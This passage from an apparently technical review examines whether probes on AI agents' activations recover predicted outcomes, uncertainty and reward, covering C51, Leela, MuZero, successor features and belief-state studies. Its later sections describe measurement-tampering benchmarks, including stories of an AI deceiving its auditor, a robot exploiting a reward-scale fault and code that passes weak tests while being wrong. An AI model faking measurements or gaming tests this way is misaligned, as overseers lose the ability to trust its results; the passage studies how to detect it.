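Sun and colleagues give some evidence against the crudest version of this explanation, that the probe only separates easy tasks from hard ones. The probe also works within each difficulty level, with AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.96. But each level mixes many kinds of question, so a probe could do well within a level just by recognising the kind of question. For example, the hard tasks include giving the date of an invented event, which a model cannot know, and saying whether 104,729 is prime, which it has an even chance of guessing correctly.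 On six sets of ordinary search questions, the same probe's AUROC was lower, between 0.68 and 0.80.

Sun and colleagues also trained a second probe only to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. They used each probe to steer one of the models by starting its reply with a sentence saying that it did or didn't need a tool, depending on the probe's output. At about 0.46 tool calls per task, the model was right 84.8% of the time with the original probe and 82.2% with the difficulty probe. The gap is small, and the original probe had 900 training examples while the difficulty probe had 600. They say the comparison does not show that their probe is independent of surface cues to difficulty.

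A better test would use questions that one model can answer without a tool and another can't. The wording is the same for both models, so a probe that relies only on surface cues should give them similar scores. If probes on the two models' activations correctly predict which one will fail, the activations contain information about that model's own ability. To show that this information is a prediction about answering directly, one would also have to rule out a simpler signal, such as whether the model recognises the name in the question.

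## Can a probe recover how uncertain the agent is about an outcome?

A probe that predicts only the most likely outcome can miss a serious risk. Suppose a coding agent is about to delete two folders, and estimates a 99% chance that the first has a backup but only a 60% chance that the second does. The probe would output "the data survives" for both, although by the agent's estimates the second deletion is forty times as likely to destroy data. A probe for expected reward can miss risk too. In a version of the box world, one route might always earn 45 points while another crosses thin ice and earns 90 points half the time and nothing otherwise. The probe would output 45 for both routes.

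To tell such cases apart, a probe has to recover the probabilities the agent gives to different outcomes. These are hard to check because the experimenter sees only one outcome at a time.

### Three reasons for a reading of 60%

Suppose a robot is about to push a door, and a probe on the robot's activations gives a 60% probability that the door will open. That figure could reflect randomness in the world, the robot's ignorance, or error in the probe.

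A robot could expect its next push to open a door with a probability of 60% for two different reasons. The latch might be worn and give way at random on 60% of pushes, and the robot may have learned this. Or the door might be either locked or unlocked, with the robot 60% sure that it is unlocked. The two cases should lead to different predictions for two pushes in a row. If the door falls shut after each push, the worn latch gives way both times with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. An unlocked door opens every time, so a robot that is unsure about the lock should put two openings at 60%. A probe for the outcome of both pushes could therefore distinguish randomness in the latch from the robot's ignorance about the lock, which a probe for a single push could not do.

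A probe can report a 60% chance that a door will open even when the robot is nearly certain whether it will. Suppose the robot can see the bolt on each of 1,000 doors. It gives 600 of them a 99% chance of opening and the other 400 a 1% chance, and these forecasts are accurate, so about 598 doors open. A probe that cannot read the robot's forecasts, and has learned only how often doors open, reports 60% for every door. A calibration curve, which groups forecasts by size and plots how often the event followed, would not reveal the probe's error, because about 60% of the doors did open.

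A proper scoring rule can help here, because a forecaster gets the best average score by giving the true probability. One such rule is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, with an open door counted as 1 and a closed one as 0. Lower is better. For the worn latch, a forecast of 60% scores 0.24 on average, 50% scores 0.25 and 90% scores 0.33. The uninformed probe also scores 0.24 on the thousand doors, but a probe that read the robot's forecasts perfectly would score about 0.01. If more training data or a better probe brings the score well below 0.24, and an observation baseline doesn't do equally well, the original 60% was at least partly the probe's error. If nothing lowers the score, the robot itself may be uncertain, or nobody has found the form in which it stores its forecast.

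Both tools compare the probe's predictions with actual outcomes, not with the robot's own estimates. Suppose the robot gives the worn latch a 90% chance when the true figure is 60%. A probe fitted to actual outcomes will learn to report 60% where the robot estimates 90%, so it can be well calibrated without revealing the robot's overconfidence. To detect that overconfidence, the experimenter needs the robot's own probability from another source. If the robot accepts goals, its choices between bets could reveal that probability, as with the door in the corridor.

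### Choosing the labels

The experimenter can also control which kinds of uncertainty the labels contain. In a simulated world, the experimenter can save the state just before the push and run the agent from it many times. The share of runs in which the door opens measures chance, including any randomness in the agent's later choices. It leaves out the agent's ignorance, because the hidden facts are the same in every run. To include ignorance, the experimenter must also redraw those facts from all the worlds that fit what the agent has observed.

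| Door | Openings when every run starts from the saved state | Openings when the hidden facts vary too |
|---|---|---|
| Worn latch | 60% | 60% |
| Locked or unlocked | 0% or 100% | 60% |

More runs give a more precise estimate of an outcome's probability. For a 60% chance, the standard error is 7 percentage points with 50 runs and 22 with five. If the world's designer sets the probabilities, they don't need to be estimated, though the agent still needs some way to learn them.

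If there are more than two possible outcomes, the probe can give a probability to each. The log score is a suitable proper scoring rule. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the outcome that occurred. Experimenters already train most classifiers with it, so this approach takes little extra work once they have the labels.

### Agents that output a distribution of returns

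Some agents output a distribution by design, so researchers can read it without a probe. An ordinary value estimate is the average return, where the return is the sum of rewards after multiplying a reward *k* steps away by *γ*^*k*, with *γ* slightly below 1. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) instead trained an agent, C51, to predict the whole distribution of returns for each action. C51 outputs a probability for each of 51 fixed returns from −10 to 10, spaced 0.4 apart.

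C51 learns from the fact that the return from a state is the immediate reward plus *γ* times the return from the next state. Suppose *γ* is 0.9, the agent has just received a reward of 1, and it gives the next state a 50% chance of a return of 0 and a 50% chance of 10. The update works as follows:

1. Take the predicted distribution for the best action in the next state, meaning the one with the highest average.
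2. Multiply each return by *γ*, which gives 0 and 9.
3. Add the reward, which gives 1 and 10.
4. Move any return that is missing from the fixed list onto its neighbours. The 10 can stay, but 1 lies halfway between 0.8 and 1.2, so each of these gets 25%.
5. Adjust the network so that its prediction for the original state and action moves towards this result.

An ordinary agent would learn only the average, 5.5, which is a return it would never receive.

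At one moment in the game Space Invaders, three of the available actions made C51 fire too early and eventually lose. Its distributions for those actions put a substantial probability on a return of 0, separate from the returns it would get by surviving. But C51 still picks the action with the highest average return, so it would have no preference between a safe action and a risky one with the same average, even though its output distinguishes them.

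Bellemare and colleagues say that the distribution describes randomness in the agent's interaction with its environment, rather than uncertainty about the environment. Their results show that the two are hard to separate. In Pong, C51 predicted two separate peaks because the exact timing of a reward depends on the game's internal registers. The agent cannot see these registers, so it cannot distinguish their effect from chance. The distributions were also often close to a bell curve even though the games are deterministic, which Bellemare and colleagues attribute to the way discounting interacts with the fixed list of returns. In step 4 above, for example, a return that was certain to be 1 became two possible returns, and repeating the update can spread it further. So some of the width of a C51 prediction may come from the method.

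Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, removed the fixed list. Their agent outputs *N* returns, *θ*₁ to *θ_N*, each standing for an equal share of the probability. It can move them anywhere. After each step it draws a target *y*, which is the reward plus *γ* times a return predicted for the next state, and applies

*θ_i* ← *θ_i* + *α*(*τ_i* − 1[*y* < *θ_i*]),

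where *α* is a small step size, *τ_i* = (2*i* − 1)/(2*N*), and the bracketed term is 1 if *y* is below *θ_i* and 0 otherwise. With four returns, the highest has *τ* = 0.875. It rises by 0.875*α* whenever the target is at or above it and falls by 0.125*α* whenever the target is below, so it settles where seven targets in eight are below it. The others settle at lower points in the same way, and together they trace out the distribution.

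To check the result, Dabney and colleagues used a gridworld with known probabilities. The agent crosses two windy rooms, and each move has a 10% chance of going in a random direction. They ran a fixed policy from the start 1,000 times to find the true distribution of returns, and the learned distribution approached it over 10,000 training episodes. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. With *γ* = 0.99, a goal 20 steps away is worth 0.82 and one 40 steps away is worth 0.67, so here a distribution over returns is also a distribution over arrival times. The distribution doesn't show which way the agent went or where the wind pushed it.

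In the box world, the distribution would completely omit whether the box gets stuck, because the visible reward doesn't depend on it. Dabney and colleagues add that the distribution is not designed to capture uncertainty in the agent's own estimates. Such an agent might output a narrow but wrong distribution in a state unlike any it has trained on.

### Win, draw or loss

The chess engine Leela predicts the result of a game rather than a return. Until 2019 it gave a single value that counted a draw as half a win. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains that this makes the value an expected score rather than a probability of winning. A certain draw gets 0.5, and so does a position with equal chances of winning and losing and no chance of a draw. Leela now gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, which are 0%, 100% and 0% for the certain draw and 50%,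 0% and 50% for the other position. Haque (2021) describes a further output that predicts how many moves remain in the game.

Chess has no randomness, so each position has one fixed result under perfect play. Leela's probabilities therefore reflect what it cannot work out and the mistakes players might make, which depend on who is playing. The blog post *Chess Strategy Using WDL Numbers* (2023) compared Leela's forecasts after the tenth move of high-quality correspondence games with the results. Leela predicted too many wins and too few draws. One likely reason is that players in such games make fewer mistakes than those in Leela's training games. The post is a weak source, but Leela's developers have also tried to make the predictions more realistic, and Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes a rescaling step that is part of that effort.

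A three-way forecast does not specify how the game will be won. Leela's forecast would be the same for a predicted checkmate on h4 as for a predicted slow win with an extra pawn. The experiments by Jenner and colleagues do not show whether the future moves they found in Leela also contribute to this forecast.

### A full distribution over hidden states

Most agents have no such output, so a probe would have to find the distribution in their activations. The best evidence that probes can do this comes from language models that were only predicting text. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models long sequences of letters from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between hidden states and produces letters with probabilities that depend on the state. They then probed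 for the belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the letters so far.

Suppose a machine has two hidden states and never switches between them. In state A it prints F 80% of the time, and in state B 20% of the time. Someone who starts at 50% for each state and sees one F should then assign A a probability of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. The probability that the next letter is also F is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. The 80% reflects only uncertainty about the state, while the 68% also reflects the machine's randomness.

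Each sequence had 20,000 letters, and the language models' predictions settled after the first 5,000 to 10,000. Balcells and colleagues fitted linear probes at 1,000 later positions in each sequence and tested them at 4,000 others. At the best layer, *R*² was between 0.83 and 0.99 for every combination of language model and process. Probes fitted to shuffled or random beliefs recovered almost nothing.

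A probe could score well without finding the belief itself if it could work the belief out from the next-letter prediction, which a language model has to compute anyway. This is possible for the two-state machine, where the probability of F is always 0.2 plus 0.6 times the belief in A, and for some of the 40 processes. In others, different beliefs lead to the same next-letter prediction, and in two of the four families the activations predicted the belief better than the true next-letter probabilities did. However, probes also did surprisingly well on many sequences in which each letter depended at most on the one before, so part of the high *R*² probably comes from recent letters being easy to read from the activations.

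Balcells and colleagues also wrote different beliefs into the activations at the last ten positions. Doing this in the final third of the layers moved the model's prediction towards the one the new belief implied, while writing in a random belief did not. Since each belief contains a prediction for the next letter, that prediction alone could have caused the change.

These models made no choices that affected the machine, so their beliefs concern its present state and not the consequences of an action. To find the probability of an outcome for a given action, an agent would also have to multiply its belief in each hidden state by the chance that the action produces the outcome in that state, then add the results. A linear probe that finds the belief can do this calculation itself, just as it could add a move to a position, so it can report the outcome probabilities of one fixed action even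 if the agent never computed them. To test whether the agent computes them, the experimenter would have to vary the action too, because the chances then change from case to case and a single linear probe can no longer supply them.

### How often will the model get it right?

A model's success rate on a problem is a simpler probability to decode. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, estimated it by having each model answer the same problem 50 times, or five times for the larger GPT-OSS-20B. They then trained probes on the activations from before the model began its answer. The randomness in the results comes from the model's own sampling of words.

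They used the Spearman correlation to measure how well the probe ordered problems from a school mathematics competition by success rate. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ordering, and 0 means no relation. Linear probes reached 0.64 for two small mathematics models. For GPT-OSS-20B, which can reason at low, medium or high effort, the correlation fell as the effort rose. Probes that predicted whether the most common of five answers would be correct also had a lower AUROC as the effort rose, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems.

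| Predictor | Success rate, Spearman correlation (low, medium, high effort) | Most common answer correct, AUROC (low, medium, high effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.58, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.78, 0.70, 0.64 |
| Small non-linear probe | 0.44, 0.44, 0.11 | 0.79, 0.67, 0.76 |
| Words in the question | 0.42, 0.31, 0.25 | 0.68, 0.63, 0.58 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning makes the signal harder for a linear probe to extract. The results for the most common answer support this, because the non-linear probe recovers much of the loss at high effort. On success rates, however, the non-linear probe does worse than the linear one.

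The last row suggests that the targets also became harder to predict. A predictor that uses only the words in the question lost 0.17 on success rates, almost as much as the linear probe's 0.18. More of the outcome may depend on reasoning that happens after the probe reads the activations. Five attempts also give little information about a model that is nearly always right. On a problem with a 90% success rate, it would get all five correct 59% of the time, and with a 98% success rate, 90% of the time, so many problems with different success rates get the same label.

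Both measures in the table depend only on the order of the forecasts. If the probe gave 45%, 30% and 15% where the true rates were 90%, 60% and 30%, it would still score perfectly. Lugoloobi and colleagues calibrated their yes-or-no probes by fitting a curve that converts the probe's scores into probabilities on held-out problems, which makes the forecasts more useful. They used these forecasts to send each problem to one of five models, weighing the chance of success against the cost, and matched the strongest model's 92% on one benchmark at about 70% lower cost. But the experimenters fitted the curve, so it is not evidence that the model represents its own odds. The underlying score may still measure the difficulty of the problem, though the probes predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than human difficulty ratings did.

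### Labelling an agent's steps

In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) studied an agent's steps rather than single answers. They trained Llama-2-7B on household tasks in ALFWorld and science experiments in ScienceWorld, both text-based worlds. After each step, they sampled several continuations and averaged their final rewards. They then labeled the step a success or a failure using conformal prediction, which compares a new case with a set of reference cases.

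The comparison produces two numbers. The first, *p_s*, is roughly the share of successful reference steps with an average reward no higher than the new step's. The second, *p_f*, is roughly the share of failing reference steps with an average reward at least as high. (Both the count and the total have 1 added, to include the new step.) A step gets the label "success" if *p_s* is at least 0.1 and *p_f* is below 0.1, and "failure" if it is the other way round. With 99 reference steps of each kind, the calculation might go like this:

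| Average reward of the new step | Successful steps no higher | Failing steps at least as high | *p_s* | *p_f* | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 30 | 4 | 0.31 | 0.05 | Success |
| 0.5 | 15 | 20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | None |
| 0.1 | 2 | 70 | 0.03 | 0.71 | Failure |

If new steps come from the same distribution as the reference steps, at most 10% of successful steps are labeled "failure" and at most 10% of failing steps are labeled "success". This guarantee applies to the labels, not to the probe that Kaur and colleagues trained on them, and it may not hold for the unfamiliar tasks on which they also tested the probe.

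Linear probes matched the labels for 83–100% of steps on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, 50–100% on unfamiliar ones and 60–95% in ALFWorld, depending on the layer and the step. Some of these tests were probably very small. For example, at the tenth step on unfamiliar tasks, accuracy was 50% at one layer and 100% at the other three shown.

The method discards the most interesting cases for measuring uncertainty. A step with an average reward of 0.5 gets no label, though the agent may succeed from it half the time. In ALFWorld, where the reward depends only on whether the agent completes the task, the average reward estimates the chance of success, so a probe could learn to predict it directly. In ScienceWorld, the reward is the share of sub-goals achieved, so an average of 0.5 could mean that the agent always achieves half of them, or that it achieves all of them half the time and none otherwise.

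### Boxes on ice

None of these studies decodes an acting agent's full distribution over what will happen in its world. C51 outputs a distribution over returns and Leela outputs one over game results, Balcells and colleagues' models do not act, and the probes for success output only a single number or a yes or no. Researchers have also measured the entropy, or spread, of beliefs decoded from a grid-world agent, but those beliefs are about the grid itself rather than how an action will change it.

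A gridworld with two kinds of ice would be a good place to test whether a probe can recover uncertainty. On rough ice, a pushed box always moves one square. On smooth ice, it stays put half the time and slides two squares otherwise, so the average distance is the same. The ice comes in two shades, and a sign elsewhere on the board shows which shade is smooth. A linear probe on the raw board could not combine the shade with the sign. A probe on the agent's activations should predict one outcome on rough ice and two equally likely outcomes on smooth ice.

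The experimenter could then cover the sign. If both meanings are equally common, an agent that has learned the rules should now give a 25% chance to no movement, 50% to one square and 25% to two. Seeing the sign again would remove the agent's ignorance, but the outcome on smooth ice would still be random.

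## Can predicted reward be told apart from predicted outcome?

In the ice example, a probe might output the right probabilities for the wrong quantity. If the agent earns points only when the box slides two squares, "two squares" and "high reward" always occur together, so a probe trained on either label may be detecting the other.

Training makes predicted reward easy to mistake for predicted outcome. Delivered parcels, won games and repaired programs come with high reward during training, and experimenters usually collect a probe's data from the same kind of experience. Many agents also explicitly compute a value estimate, a prediction of future reward, which a probe can easily decode. A probe trained to detect the predicted outcome may therefore detect that estimate instead, even if the agent also predicts the outcome.

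### Two corridors and a vase

Suppose a robot has to bring a box to a drop-off point through either of two corridors, each three moves long. In the left corridor, the robot would break a vase on its second move. Its only reward is 10 points on the move that delivers the box. With *γ* = 0.9, its value for entering either corridor is 0.81 × 10, or 8.1.

A probe that has found only this value can't distinguish the corridor that leads to a broken vase from the one that doesn't. It gives the same answer for both, so it is right half the time, and more training data won't help.

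Successor features separate the two parts of a value, namely what the agent expects to happen and how much reward that brings. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward for each step is a weighted sum of features of that step. Here the features are "the box arrives" and "the vase breaks". The value of taking action *a* in state *s* is then

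*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *ψ*(*s*, *a*) · *w*,

where *w* lists the reward for each feature. The successor features *ψ* list how much of each feature the agent should expect if it takes the action and then follows its policy, with later steps discounted by *γ*. The box arrives on the third move, which counts 0.81, and the vase breaks on the second, which counts 0.9.

| | Left corridor | Right corridor |
|---|---|---|
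| Successor features (arrival, breakage) | 0.81, 0.9 | 0.81, 0 |
| Value if arrival earns 10 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Value if arrival earns 20 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Value if arrival earns 10 and breakage costs 5 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Changing the weights changes the values, but the successor features stay the same if the policy does not change. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes this as decoupling the environment's dynamics from the reward. The decoupling is only partial, because an agent that learns about the fine may change its policy. If it then turns back after entering the left corridor, the predicted breakage there falls to zero.

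A successor feature is also a fairly coarse forecast. A breakage value of 0.81 could mean that the vase will certainly break on the third move, or that it has a 90% chance of breaking on the second.

Successor features also make reward and outcome harder to tell apart. Barreto and colleagues show that an agent can learn them with the same methods it uses to learn values, by treating each feature as if it were a reward. The predicted breakage of 0.9 is the value the left corridor would have for an agent that earned one point for breaking the vase. A predicted outcome of this kind is therefore also a value, but for a reward the agent doesn't actually receive. If the agent needs only the value of its actual reward, it can leave out breakage, which has zero weight in that reward.

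### A model that only has to get the value right

An agent that plans with a learned model can leave the vase out as well. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that designers should often prefer this, since predicting every change in the world may be hard and unnecessary. Their definition uses the Bellman update, which re-estimates the value of a state from one predicted step:

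new *v*(*s*) = average of [ *r* + *γ* · *v*(*s*′) ].

Here *r* is the reward for the step, *s*′ is the predicted next state, and the average covers the policy's possible actions and the model's possible predictions. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if they produce the same updates for every policy and value function in the set.

Suppose the robot's model wrongly predicts that the vase survives being hit. This model gives the same update as a correct one for any value function that ignores the vase. The two models stop being equivalent once we include a value function that assigns 10 to a state with an intact vase and 5 to the same state with a broken one. For the move that hits the vase, the wrong model gives 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the correct model gives 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

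Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and value functions shrinks the set of equivalent models until only the true one remains. In a world with four states and two actions, 24 numbers specify all the transition probabilities. If the policies cover both actions, their bound allows at most 16 free dimensions with two independent value functions, 8 with three, and none with four. Richens and colleagues' theorem similarly required many goals before an agent's choices would determine a world model. A single reward constrains an agent's model much less. The model can ignore whatever has no bearing on the task, which *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) presents as an advantage. But if the fate of the vase has no bearing on the task, a probe may find no prediction of it in the model.

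MuZero has a model of this type. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three connected networks:

- The first encodes the agent's observations as a hidden state.
- The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs a reward and the next hidden state.
- The third reads a policy and a value from a hidden state.

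Training runs the model forward for five steps along actions the agent took. It then adjusts all three networks so that the predicted rewards match the observed rewards, the values match the later returns, and the policies match the results of the agent's search. The training objective doesn't require the hidden states to match the environment's real states or to contain enough information to reconstruct the observations.

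In the corridor, MuZero's first hidden state might well encode the vase, since the vase is in the network's input and nothing in training particularly favors discarding it. But after a predicted collision, the next hidden state could encode an intact vase, a broken one or none at all, and the training loss would be the same. The MuZero agent that represented a blue square in Chung and colleagues' Sokoban experiments was also penalized for predicting the board wrongly.

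### What researchers found in MuZero's hidden states

A model may learn more than its training objective requires. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on MountainCar, where a car's position and speed make up the whole state. The agent's hidden states had only four numbers, yet they largely recovered the layout of positions and speeds. They distorted this layout by placing states with similar values close together and states with very different values far apart, even when the car's position and speed were nearly the same in the states they separated.

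This shows that training on reward, value and policy can produce a readable state. But in MountainCar, both position and speed affect how soon the car reaches its goal. The game has no equivalent of the vase, so it cannot show whether MuZero also represents things that don't affect reward.

De Vries and colleagues found that the hidden states MuZero computed from real observations lay in different regions of the hidden space from those it predicted for the same moments. A probe fitted to states from real observations may therefore misread the predicted ones, even if they contain the same information in another form. It would be safer to fit the probe to predicted states and label them by carrying out the same actions in the real environment.

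MuZero's predictions of reward are unreliable for actions it would not usually take. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained 30 agents on each of two control tasks and 20 on the video game Breakout. It compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the sequence brought. The errors were close to zero for short sequences but grew with each further step. They were also larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose.

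He and colleagues then had the agents plan with the learned model, without guidance from the policy or the value network. Planning worked to some extent in one control task but failed completely in the other and in Breakout. The policy usually hides this weakness by steering the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate. A probe of MuZero's counterfactual predictions is therefore less reliable than a probe of its on-policy ones. If the robot almost never enters the left corridor, its model may be wrong about the reward there, and is even more likely to be wrong about the vase.

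*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) turned MuZero's predicted hidden states back into pictures. In Go and Gomoku, the pictures were accurate for a few steps and blurry after 20. In three Atari games, errors in small and moving objects appeared sooner. But each agent was trained together with its picture decoder, which pushes the hidden states to contain the information needed to draw the pictures, so the results are weak evidence about MuZero as originally designed.

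Their experiment suggests that agents can be trained to make readable predictions without losing much performance. The agents trained with a decoder played slightly better in both board games, but results in the Atari games were mixed. The experiment also shows that decoded pictures can be incomplete. In Breakout, the decoder failed to draw the ball even from a hidden state computed from a real observation, although the agent scored about as well as one trained without a decoder. Since it is hard to play Breakout without tracking the ball, the hidden state probably contained information about the ball that the decoder did not recover.

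### Does reward teach the state it depends on?

The vase is a hard case because the reward doesn't depend on it. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) tests whether training on reward teaches an agent at least the facts that the reward does depend on. It uses finite automata, small machines that move between a few hidden states as they receive symbols. In one, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The agent sees every symbol and chooses about half of them, while the others are random. It earns 1 point if the machine ends in an accepted state, such as "even", and nothing otherwise.

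The agent can always work out the state from the symbols, and networks of the same design learned to do this almost perfectly when trained on the correct states. To find out what reward alone teaches, Allchin trained agents on 153 new automata and probed them for the current state. An agent failed if the probe achieved less than half of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common state.

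| Type of automaton | Number | Failed the state probe | Passed, but earned less than 85% of the best possible reward | Passed and earned at least 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 103 | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

In a permutation automaton, such as the even-or-odd machine, no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. No later symbol resets the machine, so the agent has to keep count from the beginning. The failures may occur because a single random symbol later on makes "even" and "odd" equally likely, so the final reward is no longer evidence of whether an earlier choice was good.

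Most agents that failed the probe also earned little reward, and only two of the 106 failures came with at least 85% of the best possible reward. Agents reached that level on 28 automata, and the probe could read the state on 26 of them. High reward is therefore fairly good evidence that an agent represents a state its reward depends on, at least in these small worlds. It is not evidence that the robot represents the vase, because the robot can earn the maximum reward while ignoring it.

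Allchin also found that a prediction objective helps. In a machine that tracks a number's remainder after division by five, the probe's accuracy was 14 percentage points above guessing the most common state. This rose to 38 points when an extra symbol revealed the state on one step in ten, and to 47 when the agent also learned to predict that symbol. These probes read the present state, so they don't show whether the agents predict the states their actions will lead to.

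### Separating reward from outcome

To find out which of the two a probe has found, an experimenter can vary one while holding the other fixed. The corridors allow several such comparisons:

| Comparison | A probe for predicted reward | A probe for predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right corridor, both earning 10 | Same reading | Different readings for the vase |
| Right corridor, with delivery earning 10 or 20 | Different readings | Same reading |
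| A fault pays 10 although the box never arrives | Reads the same as for a real delivery | Reads "not delivered" |

The first comparison requires equal values, which equal rewards may not guarantee. In the box world, cornering the box earns 45 points and the detour 43, so the experimenter would have to shorten the detour by two steps. Even then, the agent's own estimates could differ. If the robot rarely enters the left corridor and has learned to value it at 7.9 instead of 8.1, a probe on the value could identify the broken vase every time by checking whether the value is below 8. The experimenter should therefore match cases by the agent's value estimate, if it has one, and check that this estimate alone does not predict the outcome.

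For the second comparison, the agent has to know that the reward has changed, because a hidden change would not affect its activations before the delivery. Retraining the agent on the new payment would change the activations, but might also change how it encodes everything else. It is better to train one agent with a visible price that varies between episodes. Barreto and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent produces the same goods while their prices change. In the delivery task, the price should not affect the route, or the outcome would change along with the reward.

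The third comparison similarly requires a robot that has learned to exploit a fault in the reward. Suppose a scale at the drop-off point triggers the payment, and the robot can set it off by standing on it. Once the robot has learned this, it should expect 10 points without delivering a box. A robot that has never encountered the fault has no reason to expect the payment, so its predicted reward and predicted outcome still agree.

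The scale's reading is a separate outcome from the payment and the location of the box. A probe that outputs "delivered" when the robot stands on the scale may be detecting either the predicted payment or the predicted reading. Varying the price would distinguish between the two.

The probe's training data determines what such a test can establish. If the experimenter trains the probe on ordinary deliveries, where reward and outcome agree, the comparisons show which of the two it picked up. If it picked up reward, the agent may still predict the outcome, since either would have fit the training data. To look for the outcome itself, the experimenter has to train a new probe on cases where reward and outcome differ, and test it on other such cases. The earlier controls for position and planned moves still apply.

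### When every measurement looks good

Outside a simulation, an experimenter may be unable to label the cases where reward and outcome differ. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets built around this problem. The simplest is a version of the diamond vault in Python. A list called a vault contains a diamond, and short pieces of code by a "robber" and a "protector" change the list. Three measurements then check the vault's shine, its hardness and its printed contents. In one example, the robber removes the diamond, but all three checks still pass because a rock of equal hardness remains and the protector has rewritten the other two checks to give the expected answers.

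The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements from the code, then looked for ways to turn it into a detector for the diamond itself. These methods could use the true answer only on simple, trusted examples, where the measurements are always right. The score is the AUROC for separating cases where the diamond is present from cases where it is gone but all three measurements still indicate a diamond. A probe that detects only the measurement results scores 0.5, because those results are the same in both groups.

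The obvious approach, fitting a probe to the trusted examples, can do worse than chance. It did so on a second dataset, made of stories about an AI that must reach a profit target and sometimes deceives its auditor instead. Some other feature that separated real successes from faked ones ran in the opposite direction to the one the probe had learned.

Another method uses failed tampering. If the hardness check indicates a diamond but the printed contents do not, something has probably interfered with one of them. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to recognise such inconsistent cases, then applied it to cases where all the measurements agree. This was the best method on the stories, though still far from perfect.

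A third approach removes the predicted measurements before looking for the truth. The researchers found the direction in the activations that separates good measurements from bad ones, deleted it, and fitted a new probe to what remained. Someone studying an agent could try the same with its predicted reward, but the deleted direction may also contain information about the outcome, since reward and outcome usually agree. In the diamond dataset, this method did better than the other probes when faked successes were common relative to real ones, perhaps because the deleted direction then contained less information about the true outcome.

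Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond dataset. It is unclear whether they came close to a probe trained on the true answers, because according to the paper's text none did, but according to its summary table they did. The models were small by today's standards, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and they only predicted the results of code or plans in their input, without taking any actions of their own.

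### Passing the tests and being correct

The fourth dataset concerns whether a program is correct. No method closed much of the gap between the simple baselines and a probe trained on the true answers. Part of the reason is that the model was poor at the task, and if a model cannot tell whether a program works, its activations contain little information about correctness for a probe to detect. The model predicted the results of individual tests with an AUROC of only 0.77, and even training on the true answers did not produce a good detector.

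Current coding agents are much more capable, but the probes Silva and colleagues trained on them cannot separate passing the tests from being correct, because their label for "full correctness" is whether the program passes the benchmark's tests. They also note that developers often use feedback from compilers and test suites late in training, particularly in reinforcement learning. An agent trained this way may have learned to expect reward for something close to passing the tests. A probe for future passing could then be detecting the agent's prediction of the reward, of the test result, or of whether the program will work.

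To separate these, researchers need programs for which they differ. Roger and colleagues give the example of a function that should add two numbers *x* and *y*. The tests check only that 1 + 1 gives 2 and that 2 + 2 gives 4, so a function that returns 2*x* passes both. A faulty test can produce the opposite case:

| The function returns | Tests | Passes | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 2 = 4 | Yes | Yes |
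| 2*x* | 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 2 = 4 | Yes | No |
| *x* + *y* | The same two, and 2 + 3 = 6 | No | Yes |
| *x* | 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 2 = 4 | No | No |

A probe for passing should group the first two rows together, and a probe for correctness should group the first and third. In real repair tasks, researchers could collect edits that all pass the tests the agent can see, then use hidden tests and human review to find the wrong ones. As before, they should compare edits only within the same task and use activations from before the agent writes the edit.

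The agent also needs information about the tests. If it has never seen them, it has no basis for predicting that 2*x* will pass, and its predictions of passing and correctness will mostly agree. Roger and colleagues included the tests in the model's input for this reason, though they call this setup unrealistic. An agent working in a real repository can often open the test files, so researchers could compare runs where it has read them with runs where it hasn't.

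Predicted reward is harder to separate from predicted passing. One could state in the prompt that hidden tests will determine the score. An agent that is about to return 2*x* should then expect the visible tests to pass and the score to be low. But a language model may not treat a score described in its prompt as it treats the reward it received in training. If a probe's reading did not change, the probe might have found the predicted test result, or the agent might still expect reward for passing the visible tests despite the prompt.

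## Why do agents sometimes act against the consequences they represent?

The forecasting agent in the box world predicts that the box will get stuck and pushes it anyway, because its reward doesn't depend on the box. It is harder to explain cases where an agent seems to have worked out which action leads to the result it was trained to achieve, but takes a different one.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a similar gap in language models, which may represent what another person believes without acting on it. It gives three possible explanations, listed in the first three rows below. The chess results in this section suggest a fourth.

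| Explanation | Can a probe find the prediction before the choice? | Does changing the prediction affect the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't make the prediction | No | There is nothing to change |
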